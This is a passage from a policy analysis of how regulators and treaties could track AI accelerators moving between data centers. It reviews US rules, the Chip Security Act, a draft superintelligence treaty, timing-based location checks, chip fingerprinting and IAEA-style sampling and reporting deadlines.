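A rough calculation for the United States can start with 14.4 million accelerators, which is 72 percent of 20 million. This treats the American share of computing capacity as a share of units and ignores growth since 2025. The calculation also assumes that each accelerator lasts six years.

In the low case, one accelerator in twenty moves to another data center once in its life, through relocation or resale, and all spares come from the same building or the manufacturer. In the high case, every accelerator moves to another data center once, 7 percent a year need replacing, and every replacement comes from another data center.

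| Accelerators moving between US data centers per year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Relocation and resale | 120,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Spares sent from another data center | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Share of the stock | 0.8% | 24% |

The high figure is almost thirty times the low one, and the true number could be outside the range. Only the stock and the failure rate are based on data, and the failure rate comes from a single training run. The shares of accelerators that change site are guesses. The calculation also assumes that accelerators are evenly spread in age, but sales have grown so fast that most are young. If owners move hardware mainly when it gets old, relocations are now below the table's figures and will increase in a few years.

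Accelerators sent away for repair would add to the traffic without moving between data centers. At the lower failure rate of 2.4 percent, about 350,000 accelerators a year would leave for repair, almost three times as many as move between data centers in the low case. If technicians sent away the whole eight-accelerator server each time, the number would be 2.8 million. A regulator might therefore spend more time on repairs than on movements between data centers.

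A year of shipping records from the five largest owners would replace most of these guesses. Asking for those records before settling the details of a reporting rule would be sensible.

### Moving the work instead of the hardware

A more basic objection to reporting movements is that an accelerator's location doesn't necessarily determine who uses it. A reactor operator needs the uranium in the reactor, but someone can use an accelerator from another continent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) acknowledges this problem with its own map of the world's large AI systems, since many of them are available through cloud services.

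A register of movements could miss large changes in who uses accelerators. In the Colossus 1 deal, the use of more than 220,000 accelerators passed from one leading AI developer to another, and there would have been no transfer to report because the accelerators did not move. An owner with forbidden work to do could also send it over the network to the declared site with the weakest checks, or divide it among several sites. This costs less than moving accelerators by truck, and inspectors who counted them would find none missing.

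However, computation that moves over a network still runs on hardware in some building, and inspectors can check only the hardware they can reach. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to check what accelerators are doing, and these start from a known set of chips. Inspectors could have part of a data center's declared work rerun elsewhere to see whether the declaration was true. They could also restrict the cabling so that, for example, a group of 128 accelerators has fast connections internally but only a slow one to the outside, which is enough for answering users' questions but not for joining a large training run.

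If the owner moves 32 of those 128 accelerators to an undeclared building with fast connections, the cable limit no longer applies to them. Inspectors also cannot ask to have the accelerators' work run again, because they do not know the accelerators are in use. If the owner had instead sent forbidden work to the 128 over the network, the accelerators would still be behind the slow connection, and inspectors could still check them. Moving accelerators evades both the count and the checks on their use, so moves are still worth reporting even though remote use is easier.

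This reply depends on working checks on how the accelerators are used. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, and rerunning work to check it requires a data center that both sides trust. Without such checks, inspectors could do little more than locate and count the accelerators.

Even complete transfer reports don't identify the customer who rents an accelerator or the program it runs. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data center either, because AI developers and cloud companies keep many of their arrangements secret. To find out, a regulator would need other records, such as rental contracts and logs of the work. If 8,000 accelerators stay in one building for a year, the register will correctly show no movements, whether the 70 million chip-hours were used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

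## Laws and proposals on reporting accelerator movements

No country seems to require companies to report moving accelerators between domestic data centers. US rules and bills have focused on very large clusters and on chips that go abroad. The clearest exception is a research institute's draft treaty, which would require states to give two weeks' notice of every transfer and wait for approval.

### Clusters of 100,000 accelerators

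President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to make companies report any very large computing cluster that they acquired, developed or possessed. They had to say where the cluster was and how much computing power it had. The order's interim definition covered clusters that were in a single data center and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold was

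10²⁰ / (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made this a quarterly notification. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

The reports would have shown the government where the largest clusters were, but they would have been poor at tracking hardware. If a company had moved 1,000 accelerators out of a cluster of 150,000, its next report might have shown a slightly lower total, but not where the accelerators went. A company with ten sites of 90,000 accelerators each would not have had to report any of them.

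### Rules that start at the border

In January 2025 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, published conditions for companies that wanted to send advanced chips to data centers abroad without a separate license for each shipment. Companies with the broadest kind of approval had to notify the bureau 60 days before transferring chips between countries, but did not have to give notice of moves within a country.

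This suited the rule's purpose of controlling how much computing power each country had. A US company with this approval had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside a list of close allies. Moving 1,000 accelerators between two data centers in Malaysia would not have changed those percentages.

Domestic moves would still have shown up in companies' reports to the bureau. Every February and August, companies would have had to report the quantity and type of chips at each facility, and how many they had lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale. A move on 2 February might therefore have appeared in the report due on 1 August, 180 days later. The reports would not have included serial numbers, so the bureau could not have used them to tell which accelerators had moved.

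Some of the other conditions closely resemble nuclear accounting. Companies had to keep records for five years, the same period as in INFCIRC/153. They had to maintain a chain of custody while chips were in transit, count them on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the wider rule containing these conditions and would not enforce it in the meantime.

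US export regulations also cover "in-country transfers", which they define as changes in the end user or end use of an item within the same foreign country. If a Malaysian cloud company sells 1,000 H100s to another Malaysian company, that is an in-country transfer, and the seller may need a license. If the company instead moves the chips to its own second data center and uses them in the same way, that generally isn't an in-country transfer, although a license can require the chips to stay at a named site. A move within the United States, such as from Nevada to Ohio, is never an in-country transfer because the definition covers only foreign countries.

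The NRC's register of radioactive sources has nearly the same gap, since it too can miss a move between one owner's buildings.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the location of chips is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling to China. The original version would have given exporters 180 days to equip covered chips with a way to verify their location, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. License holders would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip was diverted, tampered with, or found somewhere other than the location on the license.

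That last duty could apply to some moves within a foreign country. If a license names a data center in Johor and the owner moves the chips to another one in Kuala Lumpur, the owner would have to report the move because the chips are no longer at the licensed location, even though they have not changed hands. But the duty applies to departures from the license, so a company could avoid reporting the move by getting a license that covers both sites.

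Later versions of the Chip Security Act gave the government more choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination, location signals from the chips, and certification by a US company that all its chips are accounted for. A company could use certification only if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips. Certification would check the company's total, but not how many accelerators are at each site or whether any have moved.

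*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 applies to chips sent "to or within a foreign country" and gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, because an owner who can predict the dates can move incriminating hardware before the auditors arrive. This is a good objection, and predictable dates would also allow borrowing. But "periodic" doesn't rule out surprise visits, so the department could still require them.

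Industry's main objection is technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

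A more basic limitation is that the bill starts with exports. A chipmaker could legally sell accelerators without any location mechanism to a buyer in Texas. If that buyer were a front for smugglers, the accelerators would leave the country with neither a license nor the mechanism. Makers might put the mechanism in every chip to keep production simple, but the bill does not seem to require that. A domestic register could help, since the Texas company would have to report where the accelerators were and somebody could check in person.

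The bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. In July, Senate negotiators planned to add it to the annual defense bill, along with two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says the final text could appear within days.

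The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). Such rewards could usefully supplement any register, because a driver or technician may know about a shipment that the owner left out of the accounts.

European and Chinese law provide even less basis for reporting accelerator movements. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission about their largest models, and a separate EU rule requires sizeable data centers to report their energy use every year. Neither requires reports of accelerators moving between sites, and a thousand accelerators could easily arrive or leave without a noticeable change in a data center's yearly energy figure. China does not seem to have published any rule on reporting such movements.

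### Fourteen days' notice and an approval

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and tracks AI chips. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction.

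States would have to put every set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a facility they have declared to the coalition's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is less than 1/6,000 of the one in Biden's order. Scher and colleagues chose it partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the treaty would ban a training run.

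Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days.

One paragraph requires a state to give the technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, "whether domestic or international", and to wait for approval. To move 1,000 accelerators from South to North on 28 March, a state would have to give notice by 14 March, and inspectors could watch the move. Another article presumes approval for transfers within and between member states, so refusals should be rare. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and notify the technical body as soon as practicable.

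Requiring notice before a move is stricter than the nuclear model, in which the IAEA may learn of a domestic transfer only after the material has arrived. The extra notice lets an inspector read the serial numbers before the accelerators leave. It would also make it harder for a state to hide missing accelerators by borrowing others from another site, since the state could not legally move them overnight between two inspections.

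It would be awkward for repairs, however. The paragraph has no minimum size, so it seems to cover even a single faulty accelerator on its way to the manufacturer. At the lower failure rate estimated earlier, about 350,000 accelerators a year would leave US data centers for repair. If each had to wait 14 days, the number waiting at any time would be

350,000 × 14 / 365 ≈ 13,000

These accelerators are broken, so the delay matters less than it would for working ones. But the technical body would have to process almost a thousand of them a day, and it would learn nothing interesting from most of them.

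Scher and colleagues probably did not intend this. They write in their commentary that they do not want to register every loose chip, and they describe the treaty's numbers as guesses that need more study. A negotiated version would presumably exempt small repairs or let owners report them together. The treaty does handle scrapping well, by counting a broken chip as a working one until the technical body has arranged for someone to certify its destruction.

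More surprisingly, the paragraph provides for advance notice of domestic transfers but not for a report that the chips have arrived. For international transfers, the sending and receiving states must coordinate with the technical body on custody and receipt. If the truck on 28 March never reached North, the register might not show it until the next update, which could be as late as 26 June. Inspectors could prevent this delay by accompanying the truck, and the technical body may ask for chain-of-custody records. But inspectors can't accompany every truck, and a short report from North, like those the nuclear system has required for decades, would be much cheaper.

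Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will for such an agreement. Their transfer paragraph could still be useful on its own, since a state could adopt it for much larger clusters and without any ban on training.

### Following chips from the factory

Most other proposals rely less on notices. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onward and using cameras to make sure that none leave their declared data centers. The recording alone wouldn't show inspectors whether a move was ordinary or a violation, so they would also need a transfer report to compare it with.

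A second approach is to check a sample of chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, that companies declare which large clusters they own. Inspectors would then verify the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips, from manufacture to destruction. The scheme does not require a register of individual chips, although Baker and colleagues say one would make verification easier. They would consider exempting people who own only a few chips, and they expect chips already in use to be a challenge.

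Sampling can be surprisingly powerful. Take the state that declares 16,000 accelerators at North and South but has hidden 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 50 serial numbers at random and ask to see those accelerators immediately, the chance that at least one is missing is about

1 − (15/16)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.96

The state could escape only by fetching the right accelerators from the hidden building before the inspectors noticed.

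However, the inspectors need to know where each accelerator should be. Suppose the register is 90 days old. At the previous section's low estimate of movement, 0.8 percent of accelerators a year, about 0.2 percent would have moved since the last update, and a sample of 50 would usually contain none of them. At the high estimate of 24 percent a year, about 6 percent would have moved, and the sample would contain three on average. Inspectors would then keep finding accelerators in the wrong place at honest companies, which would make it easier for a dishonest company to explain missing ones. Whether sampling can work without transfer reports therefore depends on how often accelerators move, which nobody has measured.

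Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, consider it infeasible to keep inspecting millions of chips in full. They would have inspectors check all the hardware in a data center at the start, then return for random checks, to investigate suspicions, or to reinspect hardware after the owner maintains it. The owner would presumably have to tell inspectors about the maintenance, so this scheme also needs a kind of report, but for opening equipment rather than shipping it.

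Harack and colleagues are optimistic that companies would not have to reveal too much. An inspector who walks through a data center sees the layout of the building, the hardware and the cables, but not the data or the models. They also point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections at missile sites, which were much more sensitive.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes methods the US government could introduce in about a year to verify exported chips. These include visits, video tours that an auditor directs, and measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Avellar suggests checking response times first and sending people only when something looks wrong. That would suit BIS, whose budget is small for the number of chips it has to track.

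Avellar also notes that response times reveal little about chips during shipping and storage before installation. The same should be true of an accelerator that its owner has unplugged and put on a truck, and a transfer report would cover that period.

### Fewer sites, but more moves at first

Keeping accelerators in fewer places would also reduce the need for reports. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body order a state to consolidate its chips further if they were spread across too many sites to monitor. Scher and Thiergart see a similar advantage in concentrating chips in fewer countries, since fewer governments would then have to agree to inspections.

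Consolidating accelerators in larger facilities should eventually reduce the number of domestic moves to report, but it would cause many at first. Under the draft treaty, large data centers could keep their hardware, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move theirs to bigger facilities during the first 120 days. Inspectors would have to track these moves before they had a reliable register, when accelerators would also be easiest to divert. The treaty would let inspectors accompany national officials during transfers in this period. Scher and colleagues also discuss starting with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents before moving to smaller ones, but warn that this would give states more time to hide the smaller sites.

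### Ordinary moves by honest owners

The table compares how the main laws and proposals would treat a company that moves 1,000 accelerators between two of its own data centers in the same country.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who receives reports | Unit | Would the company report the move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US executive order | Revoked | Commerce Department | Cluster | No, though a cluster's total might change |
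| January 2025 US export conditions | Not enforced | BIS | Chips by type and facility | Only in the half-yearly account |
| Chip Security Act (original version) | Later version pending | Commerce Department | Exported chip | Not in the US; abroad, if the chips leave their licensed location |
| Draft treaty | Proposal | Coalition's technical body, through the state | AI chips | Yes, with 14 days' notice and approval |

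These proposals are well informed about the nuclear system, but they borrow mostly its equipment and inspections. Baker and colleagues adopt the IAEA's tamper-evident cameras and its practice of checking a building's design for hidden rooms. Scher and colleagues cite its seals, cameras and experience with supply chains. The routine paperwork, in which two sites each report the same shipment and somebody compares the reports, gets much less attention.

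As a result, some basic questions about ordinary moves are still open, including what counts as leaving a site. A company may move racks every week between six buildings on one campus, and the draft treaty does not say whether these moves are transfers. It defines a cluster partly by its network connections, so changing the cables could change the cluster without moving any hardware. In the nuclear system, the IAEA settles this by drawing the material balance areas, using design information from the state. Baker and colleagues already want inspectors to check the design of data centers, so the same inspectors could draw the boundaries.

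The draft treaty has a procedure for emergencies, but its transfer paragraph also doesn't say what happens after an honest mistake, such as when a technician sends the wrong server or a company notices a week later that it forgot to give notice. The nuclear forms let operators correct an entry while keeping the old one visible. Without something similar, a company that discovers a mistake would have to choose between reporting a violation and staying silent.

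## Tests of electronic identity and location checks on accelerators

Recent accelerators can prove their identity over a network, and the time they take to reply limits how far away they can be. Published tests of these checks range from telling continents apart to, at best, telling cities apart, and nobody seems to have shown that the checks can distinguish two data centers in the same city. If they could show which building each accelerator is in, a forgotten transfer notice would matter much less, and owners might not need to file transfer reports at all.

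### A signature and a stopwatch

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, and publishes or keeps a matching public key that can check the chip's signatures. To identify a chip, a server sends it a new random number, and the chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. Engineers call this attestation. A valid signature shows that the reply came from something that holds the private key. A recording of an old reply won't work because the random number changes each time.

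A signature shows which chip replied, but not where it is. For that, the server times the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a reply takes 2 milliseconds, the signal had at most 1 millisecond in each direction, so the chip is within about 200 km. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, write this as

r = ½ × ρ × κ × c

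where ρ is the round-trip time, c is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond) and κ is about 2/3, because light is slower in fibre. Each millisecond of round trip therefore adds 100 km to the radius.

The true distance is usually much shorter, since cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign. An owner can also add delay on purpose, so a slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away. A fast reply does limit how far away it can be, but an owner with a chain of microwave towers could raise that limit from 200 km to almost 300 km, because radio travels at almost full light speed.

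*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that with several "landmark" servers in known places, the chip has to be where the circles around them all overlap.

If an owner moves a chip 1,000 km away and leaves an ordinary computer near the landmark to respond in its place, the computer can reply quickly but can't sign the reply without the chip's key. It can forward the random number to the real chip, but that adds at least 10 milliseconds. The deception works only if the owner extracts the chip's key and copies it to the computer.

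Satellite navigation signals often can't get through a data center's walls, and an owner can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* For these reasons, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favored timing, which it described as much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

### How accurate the timing is

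Avellar says engineers have tried a simple version of such a check on Nvidia's H100, but gives no accuracy figure. The most detailed measurements come from Alpay and Alpay, who rented five GPUs of different models and located some of them.

Their best result was for a B200, an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They had 169 small measuring devices around the world time the connection to its host computer. One device reported a physically impossible time, probably because its owner had registered it in the wrong place, and they discarded it. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data center where the provider said it was. The nearest device measured 0.79 milliseconds, which means the host computer was at most 79 km from it. For an older V100, the nearest useful device was farther away, and the estimated location was within 270 km of the declared site.

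In an earlier run, the rented computer itself timed its connections to 30 landmarks. For a machine in Sofia, the timings ruled out New York and Mumbai as locations, but not Reykjavik.

These radii also set the minimum distance at which the nearest landmark can always distinguish two sites. Two points inside a circle can be up to twice its radius apart, so the sites must be at least that far apart.

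| Run | Fastest round trip | Radius | Always distinguishes sites more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 0.79 ms | 79 km | 158 km apart |
| V100 | about 3 ms | 298 km | 596 km apart |
| Earlier run | about 32 ms | 3,168 km | 6,336 km apart |

Closer sites may still be distinguishable if a landmark is in the right place. But even the B200 result would not have shown whether an accelerator was at Colossus 1 or Colossus 2, which are both in Memphis. If two buildings are 8 km apart, a landmark at one would have to receive a reply within 0.08 milliseconds to rule out the other. The network equipment and the signing could easily take longer than that.

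Alpay and Alpay's timing test has a further weakness, because the devices timed a reply from the host's network connection, not a signed reply from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately, by measuring tiny differences in how fast its parts reach memory, and bound both results into one certificate. They argue that this stops an owner from using a stand-in. However, a host in one city could presumably answer the timing test while the GPU did the slower identity test in another.

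### Identifying a chip without its key

A chip's owner has physical access to it and plenty of time to attack it. Tee and Happel (2026) say in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to resist advanced attacks of this kind. They propose using the small manufacturing differences between chips as a fingerprint, which would be harder to copy than a key.

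In Tee and Happel's test, the processing units inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from one GPU to another. A new starting number, or seed, changes the race, so an owner can't reuse an old result. Tee and Happel ran the test ten times with each of two seeds on 24 rented H200s. They used eight of every ten runs to register the GPUs and tried to recognize them from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, and the lower bound of the confidence interval was 98.5 percent.

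This is impressive for a small test, especially since all the GPUs were the same model. Alpay and Alpay also reported perfect accuracy, but for telling apart two different products. At a site with 8,000 accelerators, though, an error rate of 1.2 percent would produce 96 wrong identifications per round. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives transport or a power cycle, both of which an accelerator goes through when it moves to another data center.

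The fingerprint also makes timing harder because one run takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who made it 1 percent faster, for instance by overclocking the chip, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. To place the chip within 100 km, the inspectorate would have to know the run time to about one part in 3,000.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional software that customers install to monitor their GPUs. According to TechInformed's summary of a Reuters report, the software could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long the chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers.

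The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects signed measurements from each GPU and compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Nvidia says this checks that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The company does not seem to have published how accurately the software locates a GPU.

Customers can view their GPUs by "compute zone", which Nvidia defines as a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The zone seems to come from the enrollment rather than a measurement, which could limit its use in a domestic register. If a company moved a server from Nevada to Ohio without changing its enrollment, the dashboard might still list it in Nevada.

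On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The software then covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs, about 1 percent of the roughly 10 million accelerators Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that its products are where they should be, which suggests that it doesn't consider the software sufficient on its own.

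Timing may still be the best electronic method available. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research center, judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspections met all four, one of the researchers explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did.

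That comparison is about smuggling, where knowing the country is often enough. Even if the method is cheap, it won't detect a company moving accelerators between two buildings that timing measurements can't distinguish.

### Seals and serial numbers

Physical checks are better at identifying the building, because a person has to go there. But the labels that carry serial numbers are easy to move. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. According to Avellar, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers already shipped to China. Avellar suggests checking serial numbers first, then switching chips on and requesting a signed reply from them. This is probably the best domestic use of the keys, since the inspector already knows which building the chip is in.

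A visit also proves only where a chip was that day. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China.

Seals can cover some of the time between visits, as they do for uranium cylinders. An intact seal on a rack of 64 accelerators would save an inspector from reading 64 numbers again. But technicians have to break the seal to make repairs. If 2.4 to 7 percent of accelerators a year develop a fault that a restart can't fix, as estimated earlier, technicians would need to open a rack between 1.5 and 4.5 times a year. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, which had to replace only 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a seal could last more than three years, and far fewer accelerators would leave data centers for repair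 than the earlier estimate suggests.

Tamper-proof server enclosures would give stronger protection, but Baker and colleagues list them among the things that engineers still have to design. A seal also doesn't show where the rack is, so it must be combined with a camera or another visit.

### Chips that don't answer

Avellar points out a gap during shipping and storage. An owner can also keep an accelerator in a secret building from replying by disconnecting it from the internet. A broken chip doesn't reply either, so a missing reply doesn't by itself show what has happened.

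US authorities have hidden tracking devices in selected chip shipments, according to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, OODA Loop's summary of a Reuters report. The trackers work while the chips are off, but they suit investigations of a few suspects better than routine transfers between data centers.

Coverage of older chips is also incomplete. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it checks signed evidence only from the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Engineers could also attach a separate location device to existing chips, which Scher and Thiergart estimated would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Inspectors would first have to find the older chips, because an owner hiding some would not submit them for the upgrade.

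Owners may also distrust the mechanism. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its GPUs have hardware tracking or backdoors. *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* (The Decoder) cites software experts who say that location checks need not weaken a chip's security. Even if they are right, a rival government would still have reason to worry about who runs the landmark servers and sees the results. CSET recommends using a trusted third party.

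Privacy is harder to protect in checks on domestic transfers than in export controls. CNAS favors timing-based location checks partly because they can show that a chip is not in China without revealing exactly where it is. A regulator checking a domestic transfer needs the precise location that this design is meant to conceal.

### Checking a transfer report

Suppose North and South are 150 km apart and a regulator has a landmark server at each. On 28 March a company reports that 1,000 accelerators have left South, and those 1,000 stop replying. On 2 April it reports that they have arrived at North. The regulator contacts all of them, and 994 send signed replies to North's server within a millisecond, so those 994 are within 100 km of North and cannot be at South. The regulator can ask about the other six, which may be faulty or missing.

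Without the reports, the regulator would see 1,000 accelerators go offline on 28 March and have to guess whether the cause was a shipment, a power cut or a theft. Newsroom America describes a signal sent when chips come back online as the toughest option in the Chip Security Act. With that signal, the regulator would know when the accelerators were back online at North, but it would not help with any that never came back on.

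CSET's design also needs transfer reports. It would make a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after the chip changes hands. A landmark measures only where the chip might be now, so somebody has to tell the organization when the intended location changes.

Location checks can therefore test transfer reports but can't replace them, and they can miss the violation that matters most. If the company moves 1,000 accelerators from South to an undeclared building 20 km away and runs them there connected to the internet, all 1,000 will sign correctly and reply fast enough to seem to be at South. Somebody has to visit South and look for them to discover that they are gone.

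## Which movements to report, in what unit and how soon

Inspectors at a data center can only check the hardware against what the owner has declared. How much they can find out depends on what the declaration contains and how old it is.

This illustrative calculation uses the same trick as the example of North and South. A state declares 50,000 accelerators at each of sites A and B, but has taken 10,000 from B to a hidden building. After inspectors count A on Monday, the state moves 10,000 from A to B, so Thursday's count at B also matches the declaration.

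Now suppose the inspectors also have a list of the serial numbers that belong at each site. Of the 50,000 accelerators now at B, 10,000 are on A's list, so one picked at random has a 20 percent chance of being in the wrong place. If the inspectors check 20, the chance that at least one is not on B's list is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.988

Checking 20 serial numbers is therefore far more useful here than counting 100,000 accelerators. It works with so few only because the gap is so large. The IAEA calculates its sample sizes with the formula

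n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones that inspectors want to be able to catch, and β is the chance of missing them all. For a 90 percent chance of detection at B, β is 0.1 and the formula gives:

| Accelerators at B that belong elsewhere | Serial numbers to check |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 115 |
| 100 | 1,139 |
| 10 | 10,284 |

An inspectorate would have to decide how many missing accelerators matter before it could decide how many to check. The IAEA uses significant quantities for uranium, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for accelerators.

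The state could also relabel the borrowed accelerators with numbers from B's list. Inspectors could counter this by having each sampled accelerator sign a reply with its identity key.

### How quickly a list goes out of date

The calculation assumes that the lists already include every honest move. Suppose instead that 10 percent of accelerators move to another site each year, and that the register learns of each move 45 days later. This is about the average delay under the nuclear rule if states report on the last permitted day. At any time, the share of accelerators that are off their site's list for innocent reasons is

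0.10 × 45 / 365 ≈ 0.0123

or about 1.2 percent. If inspectors check 20 accelerators at an honest site, the chance that they find at least one of these is

1 − (1 − 0.0123)²⁰ ≈ 0.22

So more than a fifth of inspections at honest sites would produce a false alarm. If each move reached the register after one day, the figure would be about 0.5 percent.

The IAEA generally keeps the probability of a false alarm small in its statistical tests, and gives 1 percent as an example. The 2001 edition of its glossary put the probability at 5 percent or less. With the same targets and 20 checks per visit, the maximum reporting delay depends on how often accelerators move. The lowest and highest rates below are rough estimates for the United States.

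| Accelerators that move each year | Longest delay for 5% false alarms | Longest delay for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 117 days | 23 days |
| 10% | 9 days | 2 days |
| 24% | 4 days | 18 hours |

At the lowest rate, monthly reports would be nearly good enough. At the highest, even a weekly report would be too slow.

Inspectors could reduce false alarms by ignoring a single stray and reacting only to two or more. With a 45-day delay, this would cut the false alarm rate to 2.5 percent, and the inspectors would still have a 93 percent chance of catching the state that borrowed 10,000. Slow reports therefore do little to protect a state with a gap that large, but they do protect one with a gap of a few hundred. At a site with 50,000 accelerators, a 45-day delay would leave about 600 honest arrivals, or 1.2 percent, off the list, and inspectors have no quick way to distinguish them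 from borrowed accelerators. With a one-day delay, only about 14 would be off the list.

These figures are also based on a steady rate of moves, but hardware travels in shipments. If B had received 5,000 accelerators last week and the register did not yet record the move, 20 checks would produce a false alarm 88 percent of the time. The owner could show the inspectors the shipping papers, but so could a state that had borrowed the accelerators. A report filed before anyone knew that inspectors were coming is better evidence.

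How soon the reports are due should also depend on how fast missing accelerators can do harm. The IAEA derives its detection goals from the time a state would need to turn material into weapon parts. The goals in the 2001 glossary are one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same material in used fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. For accelerators, the equivalent is the time they would need to finish a forbidden training run. If each chip is an H100 that runs at its full 989 trillion operations per second, the times are:

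| Hidden H100s | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days |

Real training runs are slower, because chips rarely reach full speed. Under a limit of 10²⁴ operations, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a state could finish the run before a monthly report was due. Under the looser limit, a week's delay would hardly matter for catching a run before it finished, and the main reason for a short deadline would be to reduce false alarms.

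### How the IAEA handles borrowing

Inspectors can also use simultaneous inspections to catch borrowing, even without serial numbers. If separate teams had visited A and B on the same day, they would have found 50,000 accelerators at A and 40,000 at B.

A zone takes this idea further by treating several facilities as one accounting area. Hakkila, Markin and Mullen (1991), in *Future Issues in International Safeguards*, explain that inspectors verify only what crosses the zone's boundary and, on a common date, all the material inside it. A zone for low enriched uranium could start where material arrives at an enrichment plant and end where fresh fuel enters a reactor's core. Inspectors wouldn't need to verify shipments between plants inside the zone.

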